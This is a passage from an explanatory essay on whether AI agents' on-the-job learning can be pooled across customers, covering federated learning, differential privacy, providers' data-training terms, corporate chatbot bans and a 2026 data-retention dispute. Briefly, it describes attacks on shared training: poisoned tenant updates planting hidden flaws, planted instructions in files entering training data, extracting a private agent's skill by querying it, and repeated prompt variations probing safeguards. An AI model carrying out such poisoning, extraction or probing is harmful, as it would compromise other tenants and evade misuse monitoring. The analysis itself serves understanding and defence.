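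For a firm in between, the penalty is roughly 2,400 divided by the number of sequences it is running. A firm running 1,200 would pay twice the efficient price per token, and one running 240 would pay ten times that price. The rule overstates the penalty for a single user, because one sequence needs only some of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model. If every employee had two agents, each generating text half the time, a company would need 2,400 employees to reach the threshold. With twenty agents per employee it would need only 240, so smaller firms should be able to afford private weights as they use more agents.

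Private weights also suit work that can wait, because a firm can save it up and run it in batches. Thomson's main job in production, reviewing large collections of contracts before mergers, is an example.

At present, the cost favours large customers over small ones and shared models over private ones. A big bank can refuse to pool its data and still have agents whose weights are updated from its work. A ten-person accountancy firm that refuses must rely on notes or an adapter, and if those prove too weak, it has a strong reason to accept the shared model and its terms. This argument depends on adapters being unable to hold what agents need to learn, a condition Patel states himself.

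Large customers' independence may also hurt the providers. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* argues that the best customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can increasingly turn their own data into intelligence that compounds inside their own organisations, leaving the providers to compete with them. The providers would then lack the experience they most want to pool.

### Federated averaging

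Federated learning offers a compromise in which tenants improve one model together but keep their records. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, describe the standard procedure. A server sends the current weights W to N participants. Participant i trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed weights, W_i. The server takes the average,

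W ← (1/N) Σ W_i

and sends it back for the next round. Some versions give larger participants more weight in the average.

Averaging adapters can go wrong when a system averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, as the simplest ones do. If each matrix were a single number, one firm might end up with B = 1 and A = 1, and another with B = −1 and A = −1. Both have learned the same correction, since BA = 1 in each case. But A and B both average to 0, so the shared model gets no correction. Tran and colleagues avoid this by averaging the products BA and then splitting the result into two new thin matrices.

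The returned weights can also reveal something about the records behind them, so many designs add secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the total of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose a hospital's update is 5, a bank's is 3 and their secret number is 40. The hospital sends 45 and the bank sends −37. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to the correct total of 8.

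### Which unit does the privacy guarantee protect?

Secure aggregation hides each tenant's update from the server, but anyone who can use the finished model might still extract secrets from it. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one protected unit, and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

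The finished model would have been almost as likely to come out the same way without that unit's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection: at ε = 1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. The small number δ allows for rare failures. To meet the definition, the procedure clips every update to a maximum length C and adds random noise proportional to C.

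The guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a unit. Suppose a chip designer's agents mention an unreleased product in 10,000 sessions. If the unit is one session and ε = 1, nobody can reliably tell whether any particular session was in the training data. But the protection weakens as related records accumulate, and for all 10,000 sessions together the permitted factor is e^10,000, which is no protection. A competitor wants to know about the product and doesn't care which session mentioned it. To protect the chip designer, the unit has to be the whole tenant, so that the model is nearly the same whether or not the company took part.

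This protection adds a lot of noise to the average update because there are so few tenants. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant AI Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) gives the standard formula for the noise, σ = C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, σ is about 5.3C for each weight. If a trusted server adds this noise once to the sum of n updates and then divides by n, the noise in the average is 5.3C/n. The next table applies this to the 262,144 weights of the rank-16 adapter described earlier.

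| Protected units | Noise in each weight | Length of the noise over all weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 tenants | 0.018C | 9C |
| 3 million people | 0.0000018C | 0.0009C |

The average update can't be longer than C, so with 300 tenants the noise is at least nine times as large as the signal. With three million people, it is less than a thousandth of the largest possible signal. Training over many rounds helps because random noise partly cancels out while a consistent signal builds up, but each round weakens the privacy guarantee. Loosening ε to 10 would cut the noise roughly tenfold but leave the tenants with very little formal protection.

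Consumer services with millions of users can therefore pool privately with almost no loss of accuracy, while business services with a few hundred large tenants can't. If the 300 tenants have 10,000 employees each, a provider could add very little noise by protecting each of the three million employees rather than each tenant. It could truthfully advertise differential privacy, and individual employees would be protected, but a secret shared by a whole company would have almost no protection.

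### A draft standard for agents

Kale, who works at Cisco, included that formula in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing, but it deals directly with AI agents learning across tenants, and it changed a good deal within six months.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, the July version of a January 2026 paper, requires every project to state which unit it protects. It warns that measuring privacy per record can understate the risk when many records belong to one tenant. The January version defined privacy for a single record and assumed that all tenants were honest. The July version also requires projects to set a minimum number of participants, track the total privacy loss across all rounds, and let tenants inspect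 the terms before contributing.

Kale describes several problems that cryptography doesn't solve. A dishonest coordinator could fill a training round with participants it controls, plus one real target. It would know every update except the target's, so it could subtract the others from the total to find it. A malicious tenant could send an update that plants a hidden flaw in the shared model, and secure aggregation makes this harder to catch because nobody can look at individual updates. An attacker might not even need to join, because agents read web pages and documents, and a malicious instruction in one tenant's files could end up in the training data and reach every tenant.

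Leaving is also difficult, because deleting a departing tenant's records doesn't remove their influence on the model. The only complete remedy is to retrain from a version saved before the tenant joined. Kale notes that a contract could state that contributions are permanent, but a cautious legal department might not want to sign it.

### What the experiments show

Tran and colleagues tested private federated training with six participants. They divided four standard sets of sentences equally among the participants and trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small, older language model, to classify the sentences. Much stricter privacy (ε = 3 instead of 9) lowered average accuracy only from 87.1% to 85.2%. The method of adding noise had a far larger effect, since another method reached only 60.6% at ε = 3.

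They also tried three attacks that guess whether a particular sentence was in the training data. Without noise, the attacks were correct up to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With noise, the attacks did no better than chance, even at ε = 9.

These results are encouraging for individual records, but the experiment protected only single sentences. Protecting a whole participant among six would take fifty times as much relative noise as in the 300-tenant example. The participants also had similar data, while a bank's data and a hospital's are very different. Kale notes that such differences slow training, so it takes more rounds and loses more privacy. Kale adds that unusual tenants are easier to identify.

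Better methods may reduce the loss of accuracy. In *DP-LAC* (2026), Mehmood, Xu and colleagues at Samsung improved accuracy by 6.6% on average just by choosing the clipping length C more carefully. Varied data also seems to help, as it does with robots. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026), a federated counselling model learned more from participants with different kinds of cases than from extra data of one kind. Tenants with unusual data may therefore help a pool most, but their privacy may also be the hardest to protect.

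### How private learning gets out

Adapters and private weights keep each customer's learning separate from the rest of the fleet only as long as outsiders can't learn from the models' answers. In the phone experiment, when the researchers had none of a user's past films, they gave the old personal model 512 public film descriptions and trained the new adapter on its responses. This recovered much of the original performance. A provider that could query a customer's private agent this way might copy a good part of its skill without reading any of the customer's records. A promise not to train on customer data would therefore need to cover the agent's answers too.

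Researchers have turned the same idea into a form of federated learning. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), participants answer a common set of public prompts and share their responses instead of their model weights. The privacy guarantee covers only single records. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes organisations that jointly train a model to write synthetic text resembling their combined data. Anyone who obtained that text could use it to train a different model, even years later.

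Owners can also choose to share what their models have learned with other firms, usually at a price. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters has released a smaller version of Thomson for anyone to download, and that its technology chief told the press the company was "very open" to licensing the model to others.

Specialist trainers also carry improved learning algorithms from one customer to the next, even if they keep every customer's weights separate. Denton's team found that a hint teaches an agent most at the exact step where the agent goes wrong, and the team can use that finding for its next client. Applied Compute (2026) lists Microsoft, DoorDash and the legal AI company Harvey among its customers, so a better training method could reach quite different industries within months.

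Federated learning could produce a more sudden improvement, because every participant receives the new average at the end of each round. But if differential privacy protects each tenant as a unit, the model has to be nearly the same with or without any one firm's data, so it can't pick up a lesson that only one firm has learned. The added noise would least obscure lessons that hundreds of firms have learned separately, such as how to handle a common spreadsheet error. Isolated agents are also most likely to discover those lessons without any pooling.

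## What AI providers promise about training on consumer and business data

Pooling requires permission as well as technology. One premise of the institutional argument is that the customers with the most valuable work have withheld that permission in their contracts. This is mostly true under the large AI companies' standard business terms, but the promises in those terms are narrower and easier to change than customers might suppose.

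### Training, storage and access

A provider can promise that it won't train on a customer's data, that it won't keep the data, or that it can't see the data. Any one of these can be true without the others, though people often confuse them.

Suppose a biotechnology firm sends confidential protocols to OpenAI's models through the API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. OpenAI promises not to train on API data unless the customer opts in. The firm also has a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers. However, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep any of the firm's text that its automatic filters flag, and people may read that text, but the promise not to train on it still holds.

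Under another arrangement, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

Developers currently train mostly on stored data, so zero retention also gives a customer some protection against training. Continual learning would weaken that protection, because an agent might update its weights as soon as it finished a task and then delete the text.

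Lack of access is a stronger safeguard, because a provider can't train on data it never receives. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* come close to this for customers who use its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host the models themselves. Under those terms, Anthropic's technology gives it no access to what these customers send or receive, though Amazon's or Google's machines still process the text. The exception is models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models". It may keep and review content from those models for safety, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

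### Consumer apps, business plans and programming interfaces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar policies. They can train on individuals' chats unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on data from paid business services.

| Service | Does the provider train on it? | How long does it keep content? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
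| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Only if the organisation opts in | Until the user deletes it; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in safety logs, longer for some features, zero with approval |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Claude for Work and API | Only if the customer opts in | Depends on the agreement |
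| Gemini app | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 72 hours with it off; up to three years for chats that people review |
| Gemini API | Unpaid use yes, paid use no | Temporary storage for paid use |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that OpenAI treats personal and business accounts differently in training. ChatGPT users can also open temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't train on but may keep for 30 days for safety. The 90-day minimum for Enterprise also comes from OpenAI.

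ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the Gemini app's Keep Activity rule from Google's privacy notice. In June 2026, Terms.Law listed the 72-hour and three-year periods, which match what Google published in 2025. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) introduced a sharper distinction between paid and unpaid use for developers. Google may use unpaid prompts and responses to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them, but it doesn't use paid ones this way. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applied the paid terms to free use too. ConductAtlas still listed the distinction between paid and unpaid use in May 2026.

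Some training opt-outs and zero-retention policies have exceptions. Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let the company train on chats that a user has sent feedback about or that were flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Google makes a similar exception for feedback. OpenAI scans images sent through its API for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under zero retention.

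Business contracts also give providers broad rights to use customers' feedback. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use it without restriction, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar permission. This may matter more for agents than for chatbots. If an accountant rejects an agent's entry and explains the correct treatment, that explanation could be the most useful lesson of the session. It is arguably both feedback about the service, which the provider is allowed to use, and customer content, which it is not.

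The promise usually doesn't cover metadata either, meaning data about use rather than the text itself. Google's 2024 terms put token counts, crashes, safety-filter triggers and "quality and performance metrics" under separate rules. Anthropic received figures on how much customers used the service, even for those on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024). A provider could therefore still count tool failures across its customers.

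User controls also don't fully cover anonymised text. Google says the Gemini app's activity settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it had already removed the details linking the chat to the user.

### Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, dated August 28, 2025, let users of the Free, Pro and Max plans allow the company to train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic would keep this data for five years. For users who refused, it would keep chats for 30 days, as before. It would not use deleted chats in future training. It would, however, also keep feedback for five years.

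Existing users had to choose whether to allow training by October 8 if they wanted to keep using Claude, a deadline ten days later than Anthropic had first planned. The announcement described the change as a choice to allow training, but the consumer terms that ConductAtlas quotes permit training unless the user opts out.

Because of the longer storage period, someone who allows training will have about sixty times as much text in storage after five years of steady use as someone who refuses.

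Anthropic exempted Claude for Work, its government and education services, and the API, including use through Amazon and Google. It did not exempt Claude Code, its programming agent, when people used it through a personal plan. A freelance programmer on a Pro plan could therefore supply professional work for training that would have been exempt on a company's Claude for Work plan.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about pooling. Anthropic wanted more data from real use but did not seek it from its business customers. However, it asked all its individual users for permission in 41 days, so a large source of shared experience can become available quickly.

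### How firm the business promise is

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contractually commit that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. A customer can waive this by switching on a "Development Partner" setting. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that OpenAI does not train on business data by default. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also made this binding by forbidding the use of customer content to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agreed. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* had no exception for customer consent.

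Both companies can change their standard terms without a customer's signature. Anthropic must post an update 30 days ahead, and changes don't apply retroactively. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to give customers at least 30 days' notice of a change it judged material, and a customer who disliked the change could leave. A newer version of that agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

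Orders that both OpenAI and the customer had signed were better protected, because most later updates to the terms didn't apply to them. But if OpenAI launched a new feature after the signing, the updated terms for that feature applied as soon as the customer used it. On-the-job learning could well arrive as such a feature.

Standard terms could therefore make improvement less staggered. If a provider changed its training clause, the change would apply to every customer on those terms on the same day. Customers with negotiated contracts would accept the change later, perhaps at renewal, or refuse it.

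A provider that broke its promise might also owe the customer less than the lost secret was worth. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and generally limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A manufacturer that had paid $200,000 in that period could generally recover no more than that, even if the breach helped a rival win a contract worth millions, though it could also ask a court to stop the training. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar limit but lifted it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so OpenAI might have owed far more if it had deliberately trained on forbidden data.

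Lost business and regulators are probably the larger deterrents. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collected data under one privacy promise and then quietly changed its terms to allow AI training.

### What software vendors may do with the same data

A company's records also pass through ordinary business software, whose vendors often have broader rights. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) notes that old clauses allowing a vendor to "improve" or "enhance" its product can extend to AI training unless the customer negotiates a limit. It cites an analysis in which 92% of AI contracts claimed more rights over data than the vendor needed to deliver the service, compared with 63% across the market. These rights may cover product analytics as well as training, so the 92% doesn't measure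 how many vendors train on customer data.

Some vendors say explicitly that they may train on data from customers' use. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets ClickUp, which makes project-management software, train AI on this data in anonymised and aggregated form.

Businesses may also use an AI company's models through a software vendor. Suppose 300 law firms use a document-review product built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI treats the vendor as its customer and lets it opt in to sharing inputs and outputs for training. The law firms' contracts with the vendor may forbid this, but if they contain only a general right to "improve" the product, it is less clear whether the vendor may share the firms' data.

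The vendor could also pool the firms' experience itself. OpenAI promises that a customer's custom model belongs to that customer alone. The vendor could train its own custom model on all 300 firms' corrections and offer it to them without OpenAI breaking that promise. This wouldn't improve OpenAI's whole fleet, but it could produce a sudden jump across one profession.

### Records that name nobody

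Removing names from business records can protect people without protecting the business. In the technology-law article *Customer data for AI use*, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, then uses the rest to improve its system.

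A rival might gain a great deal from knowing that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead, though it would gain little from knowing exactly when one machine failed. The predictive pattern lies in the relationships among thousands of records and can be learned without names or serial numbers. The manufacturer's categories are also valuable because they reflect years of deciding which differences between failures matter.

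If the vendor's shared model learns the pattern, other manufacturers can receive warnings about the same failures without seeing a document. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak", and deleting the records afterwards may not undo it.

Anonymisation is therefore the wrong test for whether pooling harms a business customer, and so is differential privacy that protects only individual employees.

The manufacturer's contract may protect it better. Anthropic's terms treat all customer content as confidential, even if it names no one, and allow Anthropic to use it only to carry out the agreement. But a clause like ClickUp's would permit roughly what Brown describes. Under either kind of contract, a provider could learn the same warning signs from another manufacturer that agreed to share them. Anthropic's confidentiality clause exempts information Anthropic lawfully obtains elsewhere.

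### Learning that may not count as training

Most of these clauses fit training in which a developer collects text and adjusts a model's weights. Agents can also learn from shared notes or reward signals (scores for how well an attempt went). The table applies an ordinary reading of three clauses to cases where a provider pools such learning across customers without their consent.

| What the provider pools | Anthropic: no training models on content | OpenAI (2025): no use of content to improve services | Google paid API (2024): no use of prompts or responses to improve products |
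|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter trained on customers' work | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Notes or skill files drawn from that work | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scores, together with the answers they rate | Forbidden if used to train | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Total scores or failure counts, without text | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed |

Anthropic treats fine-tuning as training and permits it when the result is solely for the customer that supplied the data. This permission would not cover an adapter fine-tuned for use by all customers.

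It is harder to tell whether these promises cover shared notes. Suppose an agent at one bank finds a better way to reconcile payments and writes it down, and the provider copies the note into every bank's memory. No weights have changed, so the provider might argue that it hasn't trained a model. The bank could reply that the note is an output, which it owns and which the provider must keep confidential. That argument seems strong if the provider copies the note word for word, but weaker if an engineer reads a hundred such notes and writes a general guide.

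Reinforcing a good answer in training normally requires the answer as well as its reward score, and the answer is customer content. But a provider could learn from all its customers without using any of their text. It could give half of them one set of agent instructions and half another, count how often each group accepts the work, and send everyone the better set.

A promise not to "train" on customer data could also allow a provider to test models on it. A provider that ran two candidate models on customers' past tasks and released the better one would be using those tasks to choose a model without adjusting its weights. OpenAI's broader wording, "develop or improve", would cover this more clearly than Anthropic's.

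OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, override the main agreement where the two conflict and now include a section on agents. The section makes customers responsible for what their agents do, what they buy and how closely they are supervised, but it contains no rule about who may use what the agents learn.

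## Customers who refuse: the chatbot bans of 2023 and the data-retention dispute of 2026

A contractual ban on training does little to slow fleet-wide learning if customers will waive it whenever a better model is released. Large companies have twice had to choose between a useful AI product and tighter control of their data. In 2023, many blocked ChatGPT. In 2026, some turned down Anthropic's best public model because it required 30-day storage of their prompts and outputs.

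### Samsung and the banks

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division began letting its engineers use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to the Korean magazine Economist, staff had entered confidential material into it three times. One engineer pasted in faulty source code from a program that handled measurement data and asked for a fix. Another submitted code for spotting defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third employee transcribed a recorded meeting and asked for minutes. Samsung first capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, roughly a long paragraph of English. In early May, Bloomberg reported that the company had banned tools like ChatGPT on its devices and internal networks.

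Samsung told staff that it couldn't easily retrieve or delete data held on outside servers, and that the data might reach other users. The second worry was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations by default and had only just added a setting to opt out. There is no public evidence, though, that Samsung's code ever appeared in another user's answer. Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had raised a similar fear in January, after seeing ChatGPT answers that closely resembled internal Amazon material.

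JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo also imposed limits, and Apple followed in May. Some of these restrictions had reasons other than concern about training. Press reports described JPMorgan's as part of its normal controls on outside software, which banks apply to almost anything new.

### What replaced the bans

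Companies mostly replaced the bans with products that had better terms. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and promised not to train on its customers' data. Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, that November. By August 2024, about eighteen months after its restriction, JPMorgan had given some 60,000 employees an assistant that used OpenAI's models. The bank's data chief told CNBC that JPMorgan still didn't want its data used to train the model, because the data distinguished it from competitors.

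Controls have also become more selective. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, describes a feature that lets a company's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. The team can stop a customer list from leaving while the employee keeps using the assistant.

### Staff who used personal accounts

Many employees didn't wait for an approved product. Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, tracked AI use by three million workers and reported in 2024 that 73.8% of ChatGPT use at work went through personal accounts. It classed 27.4% of the company data that workers put into AI tools as sensitive, up from 10.7% a year earlier. More than four-fifths of the legal documents they put in went to personal accounts.

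Personal accounts come with consumer terms, which usually permit training, so a company that blocks a chatbot without offering an alternative may end up with less protection than one that buys a business plan. Cyberhaven has an interest in alarming figures. It also didn't compare firms with and without bans, so its data can't show that bans drove people to personal accounts.

Netskope, another security company, reported in January 2026 that the share of workplace AI users with personal accounts had dropped from 78% to 47% in a year, while employer-managed accounts had become much more common. The share of company data that reaches providers under consumer terms is probably much smaller than in 2023, but the leak is still large because almost half of users still have personal accounts.

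### The 30-day rule

The 2026 dispute started with a safety measure. In March, Anthropic staff finished an internal report on how changing data retention could improve the company's safeguards. On May 5, the company said it was starting a "major project" on retention for certain future models.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set out a new condition that prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that deletes each request after checking it can't detect this pattern.

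Anthropic let a small group of reviewers read a retained conversation only if its automated systems flagged it for serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and it logged every access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything except safety.

The rule affected only organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, because other business customers already let Anthropic store their text for a time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that these agreements stayed in force for older models. An administrator who wanted Fable 5 had to switch on storage for one workspace but could leave the firm's others unchanged. Anthropic still deleted the text it had agreed to delete, but it declined to offer its best model on those terms. This may have felt much like breaking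 the agreement to a customer who had expected it to cover future models.

### Who declined, and why

On June 10 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. The concern was about customer data and confidential information. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives. Yet Microsoft owns GitHub, and GitHub (2026) had just put Fable 5 into its Copilot coding assistant, with a notice that the model required data retention. Microsoft was selling customers a model that it wouldn't yet let its own staff use freely. (GitHub suspended access on June 12 after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which makes early refusals hard to count.)

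ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, requires zero-retention agreements with every provider it tests because its private puzzles are useful only while AI developers don't have them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but was willing to if it could keep the questions private. In July the foundation did test Claude Opus 5, which the storage rule didn't cover. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score of 90.4% on the semi-private version of one of its harder tests.

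Regulated businesses had obligations to other people. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. These obligations could have kept a law firm from agreeing for months, even if it trusted Anthropic completely.

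### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, explains that the system would let OpenAI continue to offer zero retention for its frontier models. On August 20 Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that a compulsory copy would still exist.

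When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it confirmed the plan and named it Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo's security chief, identified by Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* as Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank would keep its logs under its own encryption keys while Anthropic ran the detection. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that releasing a better model together with answers to customers' complaints could become standard practice.

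Because the new system wasn't ready, Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. On Amazon's cloud, this covered internal use until December 31, 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, which reproduces Amazon's announcement. In the same announcement, Anthropic still argued that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. It was willing to go without that protection for several months for some of its biggest customers, which suggests that the refusals were hurting its business considerably.

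### Nvidia, Palantir and the fear of training

Companies remained suspicious after the announcement. On September 14, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report from The Information that several large companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks, because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic might train on their intellectual property. They had this fear despite both providers' standing promises to business customers, and Tom's Hardware traced it to Anthropic's June rule.

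The dispute was partly about metadata. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect information about how business customers use their products, and customers found it hard to learn exactly what that included. OpenAI said it used metadata only to understand how people use its services. Anthropic said it combined and anonymised its usage data and didn't train models on it, but the two companies' assurances evidently didn't satisfy everyone.

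### What took effect in November

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in the week of November 23 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's prompts and outputs go into storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across requests. When they find one, they send the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or responses.

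| | June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer |
| Who reads flagged conversations | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer's own staff |
| Does software scan across requests? | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the records | Anthropic promises not to | Anthropic promises not to |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still applies the June rule, with 30-day storage as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but exempts organisations that Anthropic has told they are eligible. Even under a zero-retention arrangement, the company reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

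The exemption limits continual learning. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the features that zero retention covers, and the list omits several that help an agent build on earlier work, including skills stored with Anthropic and uploaded files. Customers on the new scheme also can't run sessions on Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents. The memory tool does qualify, because the customer stores the notes itself. An agent at one of these firms can still learn from its work, but what it learns has to stay in storage the firm controls.

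### From storage to training

These firms resisted letting a provider hold their text for a month for safety purposes, even with a promise not to train on it. They would probably resist training at least as strongly, since the model would keep some of the information for as long as it stayed in use, and competitors might benefit. The report on Nvidia and Palantir is more direct evidence, since the companies in it restricted AI models merely because they suspected that training might happen.

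But many of the complaints from regulated firms were about who held their data and which people reviewed it, and a training scheme could be designed to address both. Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already let a provider's software analyse their traffic across many sessions, as long as they keep the records and use their own reviewers. In principle, similar software could extract lessons inside the customer's cloud and send out only a revised skill file or an adapter update, as the federated schemes do. Anthropic's present terms rule this out. A bank that mainly worried about who held its logs might agree to such a scheme, but a manufacturer that feared its rivals would benefit from the lessons would object as much as before.

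The customers who refused were also among the most cautious, since they had already asked for zero retention, which requires Anthropic's approval. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many zero-retention customers turned storage on to get Fable 5. Most other businesses had no decision to make. The dispute therefore supports the claim that firms with sensitive work will hold out, but it is weak evidence about the average customer.

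Zero-retention customers who rejected the June terms waited at least 84 days for a Fable model, almost three times the thirty-day window for "simultaneous" improvement, and used older models in the meantime. The dispute was only about storing data, not pooling it. Refusal would delay a new learning algorithm in the same way if the algorithm came in a model whose terms customers wouldn't accept.

### The part competition played

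Anthropic announced its retreat within weeks of a better offer from OpenAI, its main rival, but the dates don't settle whether that offer caused the reversal. More than 100 customers helped to shape the new design, so work on it probably began before OpenAI announced anything, and Willing treats pressure from customers as the main cause. OpenAI's offer may explain the timing better than the design. Anthropic could have asked customers to wait until late autumn for the new system, but by September they had OpenAI's offer as an alternative.

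Customers lost fairly little by refusing in both episodes. Microsoft's staff had other models, ARC Prize lost one set of results, and a bank could keep using an older Claude under its existing agreement. Firms that blocked ChatGPT in 2023 gave up a tool that few of them yet depended on. Neither episode shows what a company would do if every leading provider demanded the same rights over its data and the older models were much worse.

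## Privacy law and the late arrival of AI products in Europe

Even if a company lifts its own ban on training, it can't waive the rights of the people who appear in its records. A hospital's files describe patients, a bank's describe account holders, and almost any firm's email names its staff. Privacy law gives these people rights against both the firm and its AI provider, whatever the contract allows. It doesn't stop a provider from learning from secrets that contain no personal information, such as a chip layout.

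### The rules that pooling has to satisfy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When an agent works through a company's files, the company is normally the controller and the AI provider is its processor.

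Under purpose limitation, a controller that collected data for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Every use also needs a legal basis from a fixed list. AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out three tests for it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The developer must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the developer's, and this balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably have expected. People can object to processing on this basis, and in some circumstances they can demand that their data be erased.

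### A lesson learned in one hospital

Suppose a Dutch hospital uses an agent to draft discharge letters. The agent learns from doctors' corrections that patients who take a certain blood thinner with a certain antibiotic need an earlier blood test. The provider would like its agents to apply this in all other hospitals.

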